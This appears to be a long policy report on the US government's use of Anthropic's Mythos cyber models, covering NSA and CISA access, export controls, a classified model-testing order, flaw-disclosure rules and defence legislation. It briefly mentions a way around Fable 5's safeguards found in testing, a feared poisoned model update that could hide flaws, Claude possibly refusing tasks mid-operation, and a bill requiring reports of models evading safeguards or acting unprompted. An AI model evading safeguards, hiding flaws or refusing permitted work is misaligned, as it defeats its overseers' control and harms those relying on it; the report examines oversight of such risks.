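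Alternatively, CISA may have had to wait for the White House. The administration had moved much of CISA's influence over policy to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who was negotiating access to Mythos for civilian agencies. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported those talks on April 16. The next day Anthropic's Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, and sources expected the follow-up to concern departments other than the Pentagon. By then the NSA had its own arrangement.

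This second explanation fits the timing better. CISA had known about Mythos from the start, and a small team could have begun using it. Even in June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies wanted the model but had heard nothing from the White House about how to use it. CISA received the model around then, still without clear instructions from Cairncross's office, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

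The two-month delay mattered because hospitals and power companies look to CISA, not the NSA, for advice on which flaws to fix first. CISA would have to help them cope with AI-driven attacks, but during the delay it could not try out the model that had prompted the alarm.

### How parts of the NSA lost access in June

On June 9 Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that pass any request related to hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the hacking restrictions, and only Glasswing members could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one test a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

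Anthropic charged less than half as much for Mythos 5 as for the Preview, but it also required customers to let it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for misuse. This included traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person viewed it. A bank might accept these terms, but a record of the systems an intelligence agency is probing would be a valuable target for spies. The NSA may have negotiated different terms, or it may run the model inside a government network where Anthropic cannot see the prompts, as in the Defense Department's earlier use of Claude.

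Three days after the launch, the government used export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some NSA analysts also learned they would lose access to Mythos 5, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

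A US official gave The Economist's defence editor a slightly different reason, saying that the NSA's red teams (staff who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses) had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Both explanations can be true, since the order also took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing members.

The same official corrected a much more alarming account from Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner had said that, according to NSA director Rudd, Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. The correction rules out a runaway model but does not establish how many systems the red team got into.

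In late June the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives July 1 as the date access returned.

A week before the shutdown, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which bans vendor off switches. The memorandum does not cover cases where a vendor cuts off one part of the government by following an order from another, as happened here. A copy of the model on the agency's own computers, like the OpenAI model at Los Alamos, would probably have kept working, because the agency could have checked its users' nationality itself.

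### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI also limits hacking help depending on the user, offering unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, Axios reports. Anthropic planned a similar scheme, in which security organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5 instead of waiting for an invitation, but in June it had no clear timetable.

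The government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. OpenAI released the model publicly in July, and federal customers could use it from August through a cloud service that already had government security approval. Access to the public version does not include the unrestricted cyber tier.

Both companies' schemes depend on vetting, which is good at keeping out criminals and hostile states but less useful for controlling what an approved customer does. The NSA would pass any check of identity or competence, and it has a legal mission to break into foreign networks. Its contract determines whether it may use a model for that.

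### The June order and the testing programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. In May he had called off the signing of an earlier version hours before the ceremony, because he thought parts of it would slow American companies down. That version would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the final order cut this to 30 days, which the White House adviser David Sacks called "a game changer".

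*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a two-part process. First, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. After consulting Cairncross, the president's science adviser, CISA and others, the NSA's director decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Second, a developer may voluntarily give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the partners can use the model to strengthen their defences before most people have it.

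Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to the trusted partners, who may then have it for some time before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know who the trusted partners would be or whether allied governments could qualify. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the contents from people familiar with it:

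- a covered model must be closed (its weights are not public), state of the art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that the last two terms were not clearly defined;
- companies should submit a version that is nearly ready to launch, not an early one;
- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review;
- the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it.

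Nolan also cites a report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. These could be the developer's own staff or the government employees who handle the model. If they are the developer's staff, the limit would address a risk that many proposals leave out, since a company can do harm with an unreleased model it uses internally.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that the administration wants American open-source models to spread worldwide, which may help explain why it did not want to burden them. Smaller developers disagree over whether the exclusion helps them by sparing them a review or hurts them because customers will prefer models the government has examined. The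 NSA can still test an open model without permission once it is released, but by then everyone else can download it too, so defenders get no head start.

### What the NSA and CAISI each do

CAISI was building its own testing programme before the order. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI also published evaluations, including findings of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Also in May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models.

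The spy agencies won the most important part of that argument. Under the order, the Commerce Department helps design the programme through CAISI's parent agency, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about which models count as covered. On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI, and according to later accounts the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to reverse this (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's published work, and that the two agencies should operate side by side.

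The NSA also helps decide which models the military may run, through a joint task force with Cyber Command that certifies models for classified networks. This decision is separate from the benchmark, because the military could still want a model on its own networks if it hacks well enough to count as covered. Rudd leads both organisations, so including both on the task force does not provide a check from outside his command.

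The programme may not have been fully running by late August. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said at a conference on August 27 that "we want access to all the models", but did not name any company that had submitted one. In September, Defense One (2026) still described the agency as helping to put the order into effect.

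### Can a test result delay a release?

The order expressly avoids creating a licence or approval requirement, so a company can legally skip the review, or take part and release its model on schedule whatever the testers find. The only step it cannot avoid is the classification. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A company may ask whether its model is covered, but it cannot check the answer because the benchmark is secret. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand a model to an American spy agency.

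In practice, the review may delay releases. Sacks argued that 30 days lets companies comply without delay, which holds if a company would have spent the month on its own final tests anyway. But if the government wants a nearly finished model, a company that could otherwise launch at once has to wait while rivals release new models every few weeks.

The government also has powers outside the programme. Ten days after Trump signed the order, it used an export order to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, three days after the model's launch. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the evidence as a narrow way around the safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company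 said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

A developer deciding whether to join the programme has to consider that episode. After a poor result, officials might use export controls or ask for a narrower release, as they did with GPT-5.6. Refusing to take part might also look suspicious. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The programme has no public record of blocking a model, so the term overstates its role, but it fairly describes the pressure on a company that also sells to the government.

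### One agency with three jobs

Rudd is director of the NSA, commander of Cyber Command and the official responsible for the security of national security systems. Before his confirmation, he assured the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) that he would keep a "strategic balance between the distinct roles". The president later added another role, and since June Rudd has also decided which AI models count as having dangerous hacking capabilities.

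The evidence that the NSA uses Mythos for attack is weaker than the evidence for defence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that the agency uses the model in offensive operations and that Anthropic has placed about six engineers there to adapt it. That report did not establish whether the engineers take part in live operations. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* repeats the claim but adds no separate evidence. In August, The New York Times gave a more cautious account, in which the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Finding weaknesses is the first step towards breaking in, so the agency is at least preparing for offensive use.

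There are good reasons to give all this work to one agency. People who break into well-defended networks for a living can judge better than most whether a model can do it. They can also test it on copies of real classified systems, which a civilian institute could not put in a public benchmark. When a red team finds a hole in a military network, the people responsible for closing it work for the same director. Few people have these skills, and three agencies hiring separately would have more trouble finding them. CISA, the obvious civilian alternative, was already short of staff.

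The NSA's two jobs conflict when it would want different things for the same model as a defender and as a spy agency. Suppose a company submits a model that is unusually good at breaking into a brand of router used by both American hospitals and a foreign defence ministry. As a defender, the NSA would want the hospitals and the router's maker to have the model quickly. As a spy agency, it would gain from keeping the list of trusted partners short, because it could keep getting into the ministry's routers until they were repaired. The NSA might recommend a short list for honest safety reasons, but outsiders could not tell because the tests and the framework are secret.

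Early access also gives the agency a reason to classify more models as covered, because it can ask to see covered models a month before anyone else. Kosiba's wish for access to all models is reasonable for an intelligence agency, but awkward when the same agency sets the threshold for coverage.

Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to move oversight of frontier AI to a civilian-led body, argues that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help with classified tests. A smaller change would bar the NSA from using a submitted model in operations during the review, and let CAISI publish its own unclassified results. The order already allows such a ban, because it makes the government's access subject to "use" restrictions. The unpublished framework may contain one. If it does, publishing that clause would answer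 much of the criticism without revealing anything about the tests.

Kosiba said that people at the NSA will always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complies with the law. These checks guard against illegal surveillance, but they do not help with the conflict between the agency's jobs, because both ways of handling the router would be legal.

### Wanting the model and excluding its maker

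The Defense Department told the courts that Anthropic's technology threatened national security while the NSA, one of its own agencies, was using that technology for sensitive work. Officials can partly defend this position. The department mainly worried that Claude might refuse a task or become unavailable during an operation. If Mythos refuses to help a red team look for flaws, the result is a few hours' delay, but a refusal in battle may do much more harm to a commander who depends on Claude. A department can therefore reasonably accept a supplier for red-team work and reject it for combat.

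The defence does not work for the government's other argument, that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. A poisoned model would be especially damaging in a tool that searches classified networks for weaknesses, because it could hide the worst flaws or add new ones. If senior officials had believed in that danger, the NSA would have been among the first customers they cut off, but it obtained what Defense One calls "carveouts".

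Anthropic's position is more consistent, though it may surprise people who know Mythos as a tool for defenders. Its terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations, so supplying engineers to help the NSA find ways into foreign networks would not break either of its two limits, on surveillance and weapons. But a model too dangerous for the public was available to a customer whose work includes breaking into networks, the capability that made the model dangerous.

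While the appeals court's September ruling stands, the NSA can keep using Mythos only under an exception to its department's rule. The department could withdraw that exception without having to explain why publicly.

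## Export controls and rules on disclosing software flaws

The June order that cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5 was an export control. Such controls affect any company that sells one model to both the public and a cyber force, because they can apply whenever the model, its weights or help in using it reach a foreigner. Different rules apply when an agency uses the model to find a software flaw, and the government must decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and attacks.

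### Commercial export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. Sending a model's weights to a data centre in Germany is an export, but selling the model to US Cyber Command inside the United States is not. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in San Francisco is a "deemed export" to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rules mostly exempt software and information that anyone can obtain, so they do little to restrict a model once its developer has published the weights.

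Since 2022 BIS has controlled some hacking tools under entries that 42 countries agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control forum. The entries define "intrusion software" as programs designed to get past a computer's defences and then take or change data, or run an outsider's instructions. They control the systems and software "specially designed or modified" to generate, deliver or command such programs, and the technology for developing them. Exporters need a licence for every country except Canada, but a broad exception covers most ordinary security sales. The exception does not cover many government buyers in countries of concern, or any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use the tool on systems without their owners' permission. Military hackers rarely have that permission, so a vendor would usually need a licence to sell an offensive tool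 even to a close ally.

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS added entry 4E091, for model weights. According to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, it covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally have refused it except for listed allies such as Australia, Belgium and Canada. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. The controls would therefore have loosened automatically as open-weight models improved.

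The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference may matter legally, but on either account BIS is not requiring licences under the rule.

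### Is using a hosted model an export?

With the weights rule gone, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter in June 2026, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But he applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

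The legal weakness was that foreign customers used the model over the internet and never received a copy of it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

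The government could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on the original's answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet BIS does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a model's individual answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. This theory fits a cyber model fairly well, because the control list may already cover instructions for developing intrusion software. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, regardless of what users asked them.

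Lutnick withdrew the requirement on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that the order had been unlawful. A Fable customer with employees in Canada had already sued, but the withdrawal gave the court less reason to decide whether the order was lawful.

A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also concerns remote access, in this case to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS (2026) describes the rule as covering chips and servers, so in late 2026 a company selling an ordinary closed model faces no general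 licence requirement for its weights like the one proposed in January 2025. The company must still comply with sanctions, restrictions on certain military users and any new letter from Commerce.

### When the stricter arms rules could apply

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on the US Munitions List, technical data for them, and "defence services", which include helping foreigners use the items. A commercial model does not become a defence article just because an army buys it for military use. The list was written for hardware and conventional software, so lawyers have to apply it to trained models by analogy.

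That analogy is easier to draw for a model customised for military use. One category covers classified articles that do not fit elsewhere, and a model trained on secret records of past operations could well belong there. Another covers some electronic systems and software specially designed for signals intelligence.

A third possibility is that the munitions list applies because the Defense Department paid for the work. The list covers developmental electronic systems that the department funds, unless the contract identifies the work as being for both civil and military applications. The wording of a prototype agreement could therefore help decide which department controls the result. The notices for the four $200 million agreements mention both warfighting and office work, but don't show whether the agreements identify the work this way. It is also unclear whether a trained model counts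 as an electronic system.

Moving from the commercial rules to the arms rules would greatly affect a laboratory with foreign staff. For example, an engineer might have been born in China, become a Canadian citizen and now work in California on a temporary visa. Under the commercial rules, giving the engineer controlled technology counts as an export to Canada. The arms rules count every citizenship a person has held, so it would also count as an export to China, and the State Department has a policy of refusing such exports. The laboratory would have to keep the engineer away from the controlled training data, test results and weights. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign under either set of rules, though classified work has its own citizenship and clearance requirements.

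Allied customers would face more paperwork. An American company generally needs State Department approval both to send a defence article abroad and to help a foreign force use it. Since 2024 approved users in Britain and Australia have had an exemption, which excludes a list of sensitive technologies. Training foreign forces can count as a defence service even when the information is public. An engineer might therefore need approval to teach an Estonian cyber unit to plan attacks with a chatbot that anyone in Estonia could subscribe to.

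### One model in three forms

A company might sell a general model to the public and fine-tune a copy on secret mission records for an American cyber unit. An integrator might then build a tool around that copy to choose weak points, write attack code and control that code inside foreign networks.

| Product | Most plausible regime | Foreign staff and allied customers | Unsettled point |
|---|---|---|---|
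| Commercial model | Commerce rules, with no special entry for its weights | Few limits outside sanctioned countries and restricted users | Whether hosted use can be an export |
| Fine-tuned copy | Arms rules, because of the classified training data | Closed to most foreign staff; allies need US approval | Whether weights trained on secrets are themselves classified |
| Tool built around the copy | Arms rules if classified or specially designed for a listed military purpose; otherwise Commerce's intrusion entries | Allies would probably need a licence under either regime | Whether the tool can be separated legally from the model inside it |

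If the company had instead fine-tuned the copy on public examples of attack code, the arms rules would apply less clearly. The copy might fall under Commerce's intrusion entries, as software "modified" to generate intrusion software. The general model probably would not, because its developer designed it for many other tasks. A restricted model that its maker has trained specifically for hacking lies somewhere between the two.

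Lawyers also disagree about how to classify model weights. The January 2025 rule placed them in a category for technology, and giving technology to a foreign employee can be a deemed export. If weights are closer to a finished program, the deemed-export rule may not apply to them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

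A company unsure which department is in charge can ask the State Department for a ruling. It would be wise to ask before using anything learned from the military copy to train its next public model, because it may be impossible to remove controlled data from the weights afterwards.

### How agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

Intelligence agencies once had little reason to tell anyone about flaws in an enemy's equipment. As *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2022) explains, the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so breaking it put no American company at risk. Americans and the NSA's targets now use much of the same software, so a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it) exposes both.

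The Vulnerabilities Equities Process weighs those interests. It grew out of a 2008 order by President George W. Bush. The Trump administration published the current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA attack tools. The charter's stated priority is to disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

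The review board has members from ten organisations: the Defense Department, CIA, Office of the Director of National Intelligence, OMB, and the departments of State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA, which also runs the secretariat, and Cyber Command.

An agency that finds a newly discovered flaw unknown to the public submits a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation. Other agencies have five business days to respond. If they disagree, specialists try to settle the matter and the board can vote, with an appeal through the National Security Council. The members consider four kinds of interest:

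- defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, and whether others are likely to find the flaw;
- intelligence and law enforcement: what the flaw would help the government learn or do, and whether it has another way to do so;
- business: how disclosure or secrecy would affect relations with industry;
- foreign relations: how the choice would affect allies and other governments.

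The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as publishing a way to reduce the danger without revealing the flaw. Every year, it reviews each flaw it has kept secret.

The charter exempts flaws from this full review if they are covered by agreements with foreign or private partners, including non-disclosure agreements, or are involved in certain sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. The agency reports these flaws to the board's chair, but a company that sells a flaw on condition of secrecy can keep it from most of the agencies that might have argued for repairing it.

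The U.S. Congress requires an annual classified report to its intelligence committees and a short unclassified appendix. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, including ten flaws from earlier years that the agencies had reconsidered. ODNI could not say how many of the 39 had since been patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the classified report also gives the number of flaws that agencies excluded from review.

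The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot check estimates against an official figure. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, estimated in 2016 that the government keeps only a handful each year. He had expected hundreds and had only "moderate confidence" in the lower figure, according to Fortune (2016).

### When a model finds flaws by the hundred

The process was designed to handle a small number of discoveries, but Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Only 126 had led to published entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws. Some of the others may be duplicates, false alarms or flaws still awaiting repair. Even 126 is more than three times the number of flaws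 the government disclosed in fiscal 2023.

If an NSA team used a model to find 300 real flaws over a weekend, the board would need 50 hours of meetings to spend ten minutes on each. It could save most of that time by debating only the flaws an agency asked to keep and disclosing the rest automatically. If Healey's estimate is still roughly right, there would be few such requests. In September 2026, Healey and Michael Daniel, who had helped run the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued in *After the Flood* that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires changes to the process.

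Automation also makes it harder to say when the process starts. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. A model's unverified report might not count, so an agency with thousands of reports could leave the most useful ones unconfirmed and delay submitting them. An autonomous agent of the kind the Army wants could find a flaw, use it and finish its mission before any official read the log. The agencies could fix both problems by starting the process when a model first produces a working attack and requiring autonomous agents to report each new flaw they use.

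The government is also setting up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on software flaws found by AI. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts think its promises are overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

### Who controls a finding

Nobody owns a flaw the way they can own a program, because it is a fact about someone else's software. A company can own a report on the flaw or code that exploits it, and AI companies' standard terms usually give the customer any rights that exist in a model's output. Control of the flaw depends more on who knows about it and what they have agreed to keep secret.

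If NSA analysts use a purchased model to find a software flaw, the government decides whether to disclose it or keep it secret. An earlier version of the policy for these decisions, which the U.S. government (2015) released in redacted form, also covers flaws that outsiders find "under contracts with the USG". But a company that finds a flaw through its own research is normally free to tell the software's maker, even if the NSA has already found the same flaw and wants to keep it secret.

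A vendor that hosts the model and stores an agency's prompts may have a record of a flaw the agency has chosen to keep secret. Its engineers could lawfully warn the software's maker only if their contract and any secrecy obligations allowed it. If the model runs on a classified network, the vendor may never learn of the flaw. The contracts between the NSA and Anthropic are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the company's engineers at the agency are allowed to do with what they see.

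AI companies' disclosure promises mainly cover flaws they find themselves. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan, based on its work with the programming language PHP, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, will cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). These policies are voluntary, and the companies can change them. They do not oblige the NSA to disclose flaws it finds with a Google or OpenAI model.

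A vendor could write a duty to disclose flaws into its contract, but an agency would probably refuse it. The all-lawful-uses clauses now common in defence contracts also tend to favour secrecy, because an agency can lawfully withhold a flaw through the vulnerabilities equities process.

### Keeping flaws or disclosing them

Agencies that disclose every zero-day lose some intelligence that only hacking can provide. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) recounts an argument by Rob Joyce, the White House official who introduced the 2017 charter, that retained flaws help the government pursue "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise escape notice. Disclosing a flaw may also expose past operations, since a foreign agency can search its records for signs that someone used it. Civil liberties groups proposed in 2016 that every flaw should go through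 review and become public after a short time. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who had both worked in intelligence, called that "a mindbogglingly terrible idea".

The main argument for disclosure is that keeping a flaw secret leaves everyone else exposed, and agencies cannot guarantee that it will stay secret. In 2017 North Korean hackers used one of the NSA's leaked tools to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, far more computers would probably have been protected by then.

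AI strengthens the case for disclosing flaws in widely used software. If an American model can find a flaw in a common router, a rival's model may find it a few months later, so the NSA gains less by keeping the flaw secret and American users face more danger. An agency that can quickly find other flaws also loses less by disclosing one. The case for secrecy remains much stronger for equipment that few people outside a foreign military use.

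Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes writing the process into law, with coordinated disclosure as the default. A statute would be harder for a president to change than the charter, but it would have to address two problems with repairing flaws. A repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and a current model can use it to produce a working attack within an hour. If the government sent 300 reports to a volunteer project at once, the maintainers might also take months to fix all the flaws, so agencies would need to report the most dangerous ones first and help write the repairs.

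## Congress: reporting duties for AI contractors

Most limits on the military's use of AI come from presidential orders, department policy and contracts, which the people who wrote them can change. Congress can make more durable rules. It usually does so through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises defence spending each year. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been part of this act. Congress treats the act as a bill that must pass, so a proposal that would stall on its own can become law as part of it.

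### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025 with nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which push the department to adopt AI faster. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) sets out the main oversight provisions and their deadlines.

| Section | What the department must do | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell the defence committees when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and why | 30 days after each waiver |
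| 1513 | Set physical and cyber security requirements for AI suppliers | Progress update to Congress by June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a team to assess AI models and oversee their use | Team by June 1, 2026; assessment method by June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 |
| 1534 | Create a task force on sandboxes where staff can safely try out AI | Task force by April 1, 2026; briefing by August 1, 2026 |
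| 1535 | Create a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI | Committee by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |

By June 30, 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign that the committee required by section 1535 existed. The department may still have met the deadline, because the act does not require it to announce the committee. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a staff briefing on the plans. Congress should know more about the model assessment team, because the team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone. The update on supplier security also goes to those committees, not to the public.

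Section 1513, which matters most to vendors, covers insider threats, tampering and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from). To apply the new requirements to contractors, the department must amend its supplement to the federal purchasing rules "or take other similar action". Other transaction agreements, including the four AI agreements of 2025, fall outside those rules, so amending only the supplement could miss the companies whose models the department most needs to protect.

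The assessments under section 1533 have a different gap, because they are compulsory only for "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the department and are not used solely for research or testing. That definition covers GenAI.mil, which has more than a million users, but would exclude an offensive cyber agent with 40 operators, even though the agent could do far more damage. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the assessment deadlines are long compared with the pace of AI development. The department has until 2028 to assess its major systems, but it moved most of its classified work off Claude within nine months of the act.

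Section 1532 bans the military from using AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Cyber Command would therefore probably need a waiver to run the Chinese open-source model that its AI chief mentioned. The secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, evaluation or some national security operations. For the intelligence agencies, section 6603 requires testing standards for publicly available models in classified settings, and section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

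### The fiscal 2027 act in December 2026

The next act was nearly complete in early December but not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft 18 to 9 on June 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and the House passed its own version on July 22. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated text. The House published a text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled everything.

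The summer drafts show what each chamber wanted, although negotiators could change or drop any of it. On autonomous weapons, the Senate committee went further than the House. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the Senate draft kept the department's vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spelled out what a system must have:

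- operators who can supervise it, step in and stop it;
- a fail-safe that lets them take manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The Senate draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it would require the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in bills by several Democratic senators.

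The House version would give the department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, including procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for each use of force. NSPM-11 had already ordered an update of the weapons directive within 90 days. The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract may loosen whenever the department relaxes its policy, but a rule in statute would stay in place until Congress changed it.

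The main accounts of the summer drafts focus on weapons, testing and incident reports. They give little sign that Congress was ready to settle the two issues in the Anthropic case: whether a vendor may limit military use, and when the department may designate a supplier a security risk. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging lawmakers to put stronger protections in the final act. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticises the annual defence bill for not addressing the spread of targeting and surveillance software, such as Maven, that the military licenses from a company rather than owns.

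### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a separate bill aimed at the largest AI suppliers, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its terms. The secretary of defence would have 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to disclose:

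- their security policies and practices for their models;
- who has access to the weights and to training;
- suspected incidents that could seriously affect the technology's security or availability;
- unauthorised access to data or models, theft and sabotage;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted without being prompted or behaved in other "concerning" ways.

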